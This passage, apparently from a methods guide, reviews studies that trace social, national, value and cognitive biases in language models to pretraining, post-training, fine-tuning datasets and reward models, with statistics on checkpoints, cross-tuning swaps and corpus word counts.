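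Even a careful measure may track something other than bias. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) borrows two checks from psychological testing that suit checkpoints well. Scores from the last few checkpoints of a run should barely differ, and a bias score shouldn't merely follow general ability. CrowS-Pairs may fail the second check. Across checkpoints of Olmo 2 1B, its overall score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage. Some correlation is expected, because a model has to learn some English before it can learn a stereotype expressed in English, but it is unclear how much of a rising score is bias and how much is fluency.

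### How far scores move by chance

With 1,677 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a CrowS-Pairs score is about ±2.4 percentage points. Scores also fluctuate during training. Olmo 2 1B scored 61.1% at step 1,050,000 and 58.1% at step 1,230,000, both late in pretraining. A change of two or three points after SFT is therefore no reason to conclude that SFT caused it. Some checkpoints are also faulty. Yahia and colleagues excluded three early checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight model that performed like an untrained network, although the neighbouring checkpoints did not.

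Another source of variation is the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small open model, that differ only in their seeds. The final CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points overall but 19.44 points on physical appearance, from 45.8% to 65.3%. They concluded that an overall score can hide large differences within one type of bias.

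Much of that spread may come from the size of the test. Physical appearance has only 72 pairs, so 19.44 points is 14 pairs. The standard deviation across the seeds was 5.9 points, the same as for the percentage of heads in 72 tosses of a fair coin. Gender, with 320 pairs, varied by only 4.4 points. Van der Wal points out that seeds may disagree because the measure is unreliable or because models really learn different biases from different starting points.

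Seed variation matters when someone claims that a dataset or filter generally causes a bias, since a second run with another seed might have given a different result. It doesn't undermine a comparison of stages within one model, because all the model's checkpoints come from the same run.

### Stereotypes arise early in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues scored over 780 checkpoints in all. They covered Olmo 2 at three sizes through every stage, Pythia through pretraining, the ten seeds, and 25 models with different pretraining data. The CrowS-Pairs scores for Olmo 2 1B show the general pattern:

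| Checkpoint | Share of pretraining completed | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | – | 59.8% |
| After SFT | – | 59.1% |
| After DPO | – | 59.9% |
| Final assistant | – | 59.7% |

According to the team, the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining. Most of this seems to have happened even earlier, since the model's bias score had made 90% of its total rise by step 40,000. Scores on StereoSet and scores for the other models they followed also rose early and then plateaued.

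The overall score is flat after pretraining, but scores for individual categories shift slightly in opposite directions. Between the end of mid-training and the final assistant, the nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, higher than at any pretraining or mid-training checkpoint, while the race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%. An investigator interested in only one category should plot it separately.

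To see whether the stereotypes came from the corpus, the team counted which words occur near each other. For the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its counterpart with "diligent", they asked whether "Italy" appears within 40 words of "lazy" more often than chance would predict, and likewise for "diligent". The standard measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

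Here P(u, v) is how often the two words occur together, and P(u) and P(v) are how often each occurs overall. The difference between the PMI for "lazy" and the PMI for "diligent" shows which association is stronger in the corpus. Yahia and colleagues correlated this difference with the model's preference across all items, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

The correlation was absent in untrained models, significant from step 2,000 onward in both Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and still present in Olmo 2 after post-training. This partly addresses the concern about fluency, because better English alone wouldn't make a model favour the same stereotypes as its corpus. The evidence is still correlational, because the team didn't retrain the models without the sentences in question.

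They also looked inside base models and assistants from the Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the internal representation of the word that triggers the stereotype, such as "Italy", then restored the original values one position and layer at a time to see where the preference came back. It came back in mostly the same places before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model restored the assistant's preference about as well as the assistant's own values did. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and inconsistently. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in Olmo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Post-training seems to have left the associations largely unchanged.

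Yahia and colleagues infer that correcting bias effectively requires changing pretraining. Their evidence does not establish this, because targeted post-training might still correct a stereotype that ordinary post-training leaves in place.

### Data recipes and filters

If stereotypes form in pretraining, the choice of text should affect them. Yahia and colleagues tested this by scoring 25 models from DataDecide, a public set of models. Each had 1 billion weights and the same training budget but a different recipe of pretraining text. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%, so every model scored above 50% on both.

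Most changes to the training data had no simple effect on the bias scores. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus, Dolma 1.7, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline, another corpus, and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either corpus alone (61.0% and 61.9%).

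Quality filters had effects that depended on the corpus and the filter:

| Pretraining text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, a mix of web text | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Its top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Its top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Its top 10% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Its top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

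The DCLM classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus by 3.7 points and lowered it for the other by 1.9. Either change could be due to chance, since there was only one model per recipe and the scores of the Pythia seeds varied by almost 4 points. The 7.2-point fall under the strictest FineWeb-Edu filter is less likely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the two models don't overlap and the milder version of the filter also lowered the score. The prompt behind this classifier doesn't mention stereotypes. But the same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

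### Favouring a country arises in post-training

Bladon and Bent reached a very different result for national bias. They tested the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion weights on disputes covering all 28 pairings of eight countries. Three of the models came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not significantly different from neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91. This increase of 3.06 multiplied the odds of favouring China by exp(3.06), or about 21. The paper reports an 18-fold shift, but 18 is exp(2.91), the chat model's final odds. The typical probability of choosing China over its opponent rose from about 46% to 95%.

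The Western models all moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. The Chinese models differed among themselves:

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and this result held up under several changes to the test. The standard prompt for chat models includes a neutral sentence about valid perspectives on both sides, which the base models didn't receive. When the researchers gave the sentence to both versions or to neither, the shift stayed between 3.20 and 3.35. Three other wordings of the question didn't change the sign. With invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so the preference doesn't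 depend only on facts about real countries. Instructing Qwen to answer neutrally roughly halved the bias.

The size of the bias depends on how it is measured. When Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing, its log-odds for China were only +0.84. The same change made GLM's bias larger, moving its log-odds from −0.10 to −2.47. Prompt language also mattered. Qwen's forced-choice score fell to +1.92 in Chinese, and Mistral's chat model favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same language and answer format.

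The general claim that post-training moves models toward their makers' countries or regions has weaker support than the Qwen result. Six of the seven models moved in that direction, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032.

Two of the six also have measurement problems. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of 0.0004, and its chat model gave them only 0.09 in English, so their scores reflect a small fraction of what the models would write. GLM's "base" model already had strong preferences between countries, and post-training evened them out, the reverse of what happened in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model's training already included instruction data, which would make it unsuitable as a "before" measurement. Without GLM,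 the count is five of six (p = 0.22), and without either GLM or Mistral, it is four of five (p = 0.38).

A base model may also have a bias that this test doesn't detect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might then sometimes make the bias measurable instead of creating it. Qwen's base model gave almost all its probability to the two letters and still tested neutral, so an undetected bias is less likely in Qwen but still possible.

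### Why the two results can both be right

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed stereotypes, while Bladon and Bent found that it introduced national preferences. A model can learn a stereotype such as "old people can't learn new tricks" from words that often occur together on web pages. Judging which of two countries behaved better in an imaginary dispute is closer to giving advice, which developers train an assistant to do. Both papers include Qwen2.5 models. Post-training changed the strength of gender, race and profession stereotypes by less than 10% in the 1.5-billion-weight version, but raised the odds of siding with China about 21-fold in the 7-billion-weight version.

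The measures also differ in what they can miss. CrowS-Pairs scores sentences outside any conversation, so it could miss a bias that affects only an assistant's answers. The forced-choice test may miss what a base model has learned but doesn't express when choosing between letters. Plain-text tests can still detect changes from post-training, though, as Nguyen's coin-flip test did.

Model size may also contribute to the disagreement. Yahia and colleagues tracked scores in models of up to 13 billion weights, but studied internal mechanisms only in models of up to 1.5 billion. Nguyen found that the preference for harmless outcomes generally grew with size within a model family, so results from a small model may understate the effect of post-training on a larger one. Running both tests on every checkpoint of one open model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures rather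 than the models.

### Narrowing the search within post-training

Bladon and Bent had only two checkpoints per model, so they couldn't tell whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning was responsible. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves and saved checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

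Two measures describe how each stance changes during a training stage. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability between the start and end of the stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. During supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Most of the change therefore happened in the first tenth of the stage, which a checkpoint from the end of the stage would not have shown.

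Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the stances less. With DPO, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13, although another method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data. The winning and losing answers usually took nearly the same position, so comparing them taught the model little about values. When they built pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training could change the model's stances.

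Nguyen's test gave a different result for the lean toward harmless outcomes. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this lean was flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think also went through DPO but never developed it, so DPO alone does not explain the lean. Nguyen suggests that the content of the DPO pairs explains the difference, since Instruct's pairs compare chat answers and Think's compare the quality of reasoning. This is plausible, but the models' training also differs in other ways.

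### From the stage to its cause

Even after the stage is found, any dataset or instruction within it could be the cause of the bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, faced this problem with Olmo 3 7B. They had four checkpoints write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, then used a classifier to infer the gender the model had assumed. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Where the base model wrote equal numbers of men and women, an odds ratio of 2.31 would mean about 70% women. Stereotypes about particular jobs persisted throughout, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women.

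The confidence intervals for the three later stages overlap heavily, so the evidence points mainly to the step from the base model to SFT. Gadhia and colleagues searched the SFT data for an explanation and didn't find one. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male.

The jump in the score has at least two other possible sources. Some of it may come from the prompt wording, which changed at the same step. The base model continued the opening of a first-person story, while the later checkpoints followed an instruction to write one. The team also treated the SFT checkpoint as if it were trained directly from the base model, but training on Olmo 3 Think's 2.3 million SFT examples came in between, and the gender count didn't include those examples.

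Investigators can sometimes tell from the weights alone that an assistant was not trained from the base model they assumed. Yahia and colleagues found that the weights of the Olmo 2 1B assistant had a similarity of 0.995 with the last mid-training checkpoint they examined, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction, but almost zero with the published base model. The assistant was therefore not trained from the published base model, and comparing the two would mix the effects of post-training with differences between separate models.

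A stage comparison also doesn't reveal what anyone intended. Post-training consists largely of data, although the title of Bladon and Bent's paper blames "the humans, not the data". Bladon and Bent say they can't distinguish a deliberate goal from a side effect of training for something else. Alibaba's annotators might have followed a guideline about China, or its engineers might have used answers from a model that already favoured China. Both would produce the same jump between the base and chat models. To tell them apart, someone would need to repeat the training with either the guideline or the answers changed.

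## Swapping base models and datasets to separate their effects

A checkpoint comparison can't rule out that the base model already had a bias and fine-tuning only brought it out. In that case, many other datasets would have had the same effect, and replacing the fine-tuning data would achieve little.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and similar biases in which a cue in the prompt sways the answer. For four of five models, the base version gave in to the cues on only about 0.2% to 4% as many items as the post-trained version, so comparing behavior before and after post-training would suggest that the bias came from post-training. But the base models already had a weak form of the internal pattern behind the bias, and post-training made it three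 to five times stronger.

### The two-by-two design

An investigator can separate the effects of the base model and the dataset by training each of two base models, A and B, on each of two fine-tuning datasets, 1 and 2. The investigator keeps all other settings the same, repeats each combination with several random seeds, and measures the bias in every assistant. The invented scores below are log-odds of agreeing that childcare should be free, where 1.4 means about four agreements for every disagreement.

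| Cause of the bias | A + 1 | A + 2 | B + 1 | B + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Both, each adding half | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one developer released base model A trained on dataset 1 and another released base model B trained on dataset 2. Those two assistants score 1.4 and 0 in all four cases, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. We can distinguish the cases by also scoring the swapped combinations, A trained on dataset 2 and B trained on dataset 1.

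The effect of the base model is the difference in bias between models A and B on the same dataset, averaged over the two datasets. The effect of the dataset is the difference between datasets 1 and 2 in the same model, averaged over the two models. Both effects are 0.7 if the model and the dataset each add half of the bias, but they are also 0.7 if the bias arises only when the two are combined. To tell these cases apart, the investigator also needs the interaction, which is the effect of the dataset in A minus its effect in B. It is 0 if the contributions of the model and the dataset add up and 1.4 if the bias arises only from the combination.

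Scores also vary between fine-tuning seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3, three seeds per combination give the base-model effect a standard error of about 0.17. The interaction has a standard error of about 0.35, so an experiment that can detect the main effects may be too small to show whether the base model's effect depends on the dataset.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design, which they call cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. The base models were OLMo-7B, an early member of the Olmo series, and T5-11B. The datasets were Tulu-2, a set of conversations used for the original OLMo assistant, and Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks used for the T5 assistant. The researchers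 trained each base model on each dataset with three seeds, making twelve models.

They chose this pair partly because fine-tuning had pushed the two models in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by its believability instead of its logic, OLMo went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 afterwards, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Both base models scored close to zero, so someone comparing the scores before and after would blame the fine-tuning data in each case.

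Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases, most with 1,000 test cases each. Every case compares a neutral question with a loaded one. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of its testing equipment a company should allocate to a new procedure, then asked again after mentioning 74%. If the answer rises from 50% to 60%, the score is the difference divided by the larger answer, 10/60, or about 0.17. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model leans the opposite way from humans. The team treats scores within 0.088 of zero as noise.

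Four of the biases show how differently the results can turn out. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

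Belief bias depends on the base model. Results were negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs, whichever dataset the team used, so the original assistants did not move in opposite directions because of their different data. The framing effect, a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently, also depends on the base model.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the dataset. Every run on Tulu-2 scored higher than every run on Flan. But the pattern may be specific to this experiment, because the original OLMo assistant, also fine-tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02.

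Scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, mainly reflect random variation between training seeds. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were almost the same (45%, 46% and 45%), so testing general ability would not have revealed the difference. With a single seed, the team could have concluded either that Tulu-2 makes OLMo strongly averse to the status quo or that it makes OLMo favor the status quo.

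### How strongly the models cluster

To compare the models across all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point, which they call a bias vector. They then asked whether the points group better by base model or by fine-tuning dataset. One of their measures is the silhouette. For each model, it uses the average distance *a* to the other models in its own group and the average distance *b* to the models in the other group:

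silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The result is averaged over the models. It would be 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The team calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios:

| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | Scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
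| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The team shuffled the group labels 100 times to see how often random groupings would do as well. Grouping by base model passed this test at both levels of detail, while grouping by dataset passed only with the scenario scores. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning makes minor adjustments.

Sharing a base model clearly has a larger effect than sharing a dataset, but both produce weak clusters. The average distance between two models was 1.183 if they shared a base model and 1.327 if they didn't, a reduction of only about 11%. Sharing a dataset reduced the distance by about 4%. Most of the variation among the models is therefore within the groups, and some of it comes from seed noise.

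The overall result is therefore a poor guide to any single bias. Someone who relied on it to investigate loss aversion would look for the cause in pretraining, although the loss aversion scores in this experiment depended on the dataset. An investigator should run the swap on the bias in question and use the overall result only to decide where to look first.

The retrained models also reproduced the original assistants imperfectly. Their average scores correlated with the originals' at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The team counts about two thirds of the biases as matching, but both versions scored near zero on many of these. The original OLMo assistant scored clearly away from zero on 11 biases, and a majority of the retrained models agreed on the direction of only four.

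One reason may be that the team scaled down the fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. Both choices could limit how far fine-tuning changes a model, and so overstate the base model's effect relative to the dataset's. The belief bias scores for T5 fit this concern, since the original Flan assistant scored 0.50 and the retrained ones averaged 0.10.

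To check the result without these shortcuts, Itzhak and colleagues tested six assistants that other groups had fully fine-tuned. Three were built on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and each had been fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 data or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset, much as before. This is useful support, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a shuffling test could not have reached the usual 5% significance level.

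Swapping OLMo for T5 also changes the architecture and size of the model, not just its pretraining text. The swap shows that something about the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data, but it can't show that the pretraining text is the cause.

### Stances that follow the dataset

Bhatia and colleagues also fully fine-tuned four base models, two each from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, separately on WildChat and Alpaca, and got the opposite result for opinions. Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. In both families, models trained on WildChat tended to take neutral positions, while models trained on Alpaca tended to support whatever the question was about. For Llama 3 3B, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01,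 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

The stances in each dataset match those of the models trained on it. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers.

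The two studies differ in their fine-tuning methods, but the kind of bias probably matters too. WildChat and Alpaca contain many direct examples of how to answer a question about immigration, which a model can imitate. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few examples of someone allocating more equipment after hearing a number. When the fine-tuning data rarely demonstrate a behaviour, the base model has more influence on it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require measuring both kinds of bias in the same models.

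### Values that reward models inherit

The base model also influences the scores used in later training, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They want the reward model to predict how annotators would judge answers that none of them has seen.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love",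 and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues (2026) measured this difference using word lists that psychologists had compiled and checked. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "love". The team had the ten reward models rank these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

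For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the ranks reflect values and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

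A second set of lists for moral concepts gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, as both the best thing and the worst thing. This looks more like a general preference for those words than a value.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

The public reward models differ in many ways, so the team looked for the same agency and communion pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the lists as answers. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had no post-training.

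They then searched the whole vocabulary for the words that most distinguish the two families. The reward-training formula can be turned around for this purpose: given two language models, it yields the reward that would turn one into the other, which is proportional to the difference between their log-probabilities. In practice, very rare tokens swamp this measure. A meaningless token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁹ in Llama has a log-probability difference of 6.9, while a word that goes from 1% to 50% has a difference of only 3.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the token's average probability in the two models:

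score = ½ (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × (ln p_Llama − ln p_Gemma)

The word now scores about 1.0, and the meaningless token scores close to zero. As a check, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the measure recovered all ten.

"Freedom" was the token that moved most toward Llama in the comparison of the small instruction-tuned models, and "Love" moved most toward Gemma, apart from a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

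### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same settings and preference data for each base model. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, so "base model" here includes Meta's and Google's own post-training. For preference data, they used either the Skywork set of about 77,000 pairs or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

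The gap was widest at the start of training. On the Skywork data, the two reward models moved closer together as the Gemma-based one raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words like "families". After about a third of the training, the ranks settled, but a gap remained. Its size depended on the amount of data and very little on the source. The team estimates that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

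The gap stayed open in two other cases, so that number is not a general threshold. In the first, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more toward communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on Skywork, even with 106,000 pairs. The second case is a pair of public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that still differed strikingly after training on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on the Skywork data. Their developers had added a regularizer, a term in the training objective that preserves the model's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved the original values. Nobody has tested this by training the same models with and without the regularizer.

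These experiments have some of the same weaknesses as the cross-tuning study. The team used LoRA and fixed the random seeds instead of varying them, so seed noise may account for some of the differences between individual runs. They also tracked the trained models with a single question. But the same lean appears in the public reward models, in the probabilities of the pretrained language models and across a wide range of sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training.

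### Why guidelines can't fully explain a reward model's scores

The usual training method for reward models helps explain how such values survive. It treats the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as a function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When a reward model scores one answer two points above another, the modeled probability that an annotator prefers the first is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, so it directly constrains only the comparisons they made. If they compared thousands of answers about cooking and programming but never compared an answer praising freedom with one praising love, a reward model that scores freedom higher and one that scores love higher can fit their choices equally well. Which one training produces depends on how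 the model generalizes, and that depends partly on the language model it started from.

A reward model trained to reflect annotators' judgements therefore also reflects values that no annotator was asked about. An investigator could read all the guidelines, confirm that the annotators followed them, and still fail to explain why "Freedom" outscores "Love". The inventory of instructions needs to include the language model behind each reward model, and its version. To find out how much of a suspicious score comes from the guidelines, the investigator can train a second reward model from a different base on the same pairs. If the two models score differently, the pairs and guidelines alone can't explain the suspicious score.

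A developer may also import values from another company's model without intending to. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. They tested the resulting models on situations such as telling a friend what one thinks of a bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. As expected, UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than HH-RLHF did, which stresses harmlessness. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama throughout.

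The study trained models with DPO and PPO, but only PPO used a separate reward model, the public ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. On one measure, the balance between informativeness and kindness that a speaker tries to project, all four PPO combinations ended at about 0.7, while Qwen trained with DPO came close to 1, or fully informative. The PPO models may have scored alike because they shared a reward model, and its Llama origins may have contributed. Murthy and colleagues did not try a reward model with a different base, so this is a guess.

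### When a swap is affordable

Many research groups can swap fine-tuning data. In the cross-tuning study, a run on four graphics processors took about five days for OLMo and ten for T5, so the twelve runs would occupy one such machine for about three months. Reward models with 2 or 3 billion weights need much less computing. Swapping pretraining data is usually infeasible, but an investigator can use models that others have trained for the purpose, such as the 25 models with different text recipes that Yahia and colleagues scored for stereotypes.

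A study can start by checking whether the swapped models already exist. Itzhak and colleagues only had to test the six Llama 2 and Mistral assistants, because other groups had already fine-tuned them for their own reasons. Such models differ in more than the base and the data, so a weak result is hard to interpret, though a clear one is still informative. Comparing the word probabilities of two base models, as Christian and colleagues did, also requires no training. If the base models already differ in the bias, fine-tuning data can't be its only source.

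When a full swap costs too much, an investigator can change a smaller part of the training. Bhatia and colleagues did this with preference data. They had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made two versions of the dataset with identical text, one marking the supporting answers as better and the other marking the opposing answers as better. Reversing the marks this way separated their effect from that of the wording. DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were marked as better, but moved it only part of the way toward opposition when the marks were reversed. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either case. The result therefore depended on the marks, the earlier training and the algorithm.

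Leaving out a training stage is another partial swap. Engels, Conmy and colleagues (*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, 2026) gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and found that they scored much like the released models on safety tests. Later stages therefore seem to have contributed little to those scores. Both models received the same fine-tuning mixture, so separating its influence from that of pretraining would require another run with a different mixture.

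Shorter runs and smaller models also save money. Most of the change in these studies came early, in the first quarter of preference training for Murthy and colleagues and in roughly the first third for the reward models on Skywork data. A short run can therefore suggest the direction of an effect, but it is less reliable for the final size. A small model may not behave like a large one, as the growing gap between "Freedom" and "Love" shows.

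Before any swap, the investigator should also check the base models for post-training material like that in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Qwen2.5 was the only base model in the sycophancy study that did not fit the pattern. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so behaviors those assistants learned in post-training could have entered the base model. The pretraining corpus Dolma 1.7 includes Flan, which Itzhak and colleagues used for fine-tuning. If a base model has already trained on one of the two datasets, fine-tuning it on the other doesn't undo that exposure, and the investigator will attribute some of the first dataset's effect to the base model.

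## Searching the training data for the bias

Once the evidence points to a training stage, the next step is to examine that stage's data. These datasets are too large to read in full, since even Olmo 3's SFT set has over two million examples. Investigators can instead classify a random sample, search for wording from the model's answers or, for preference data, compare the winning answers with the losing ones.

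### Counting words

Word counts can be enough to trace a bias when it concerns which people a text mentions. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo 7B, for the source of gender bias about occupations. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents that mention it and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "his", in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 85%. Women were also rarer in the data than in US employment statistics.

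The team then collected over three million texts about these occupations from the base model and two post-trained versions. In the base model's texts, the share of women was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus, so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. After SFT, the share was 10.5 points higher than in the corpus, and after DPO it was 27.1 points higher.

The SFT data don't fully explain this reversal, because male words still outnumbered female ones there by 61% to 39%. In the DPO data, the average imbalance between male and female words was smaller in the winning answers (12.8%) than in the losing ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model toward women. That is plausible given how DPO works, but the prompts also changed, since the base model continued sentences such as "The [occupation] went to", while the SFT and DPO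 models answered requests to describe a person.

### Classifying documents by political leaning

Political opinions are harder to detect by counting words, because supporters and opponents of a policy use many of the same ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore used language models to detect them. They randomly sampled up to 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and up to 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They used the whole DPO set because it is small.

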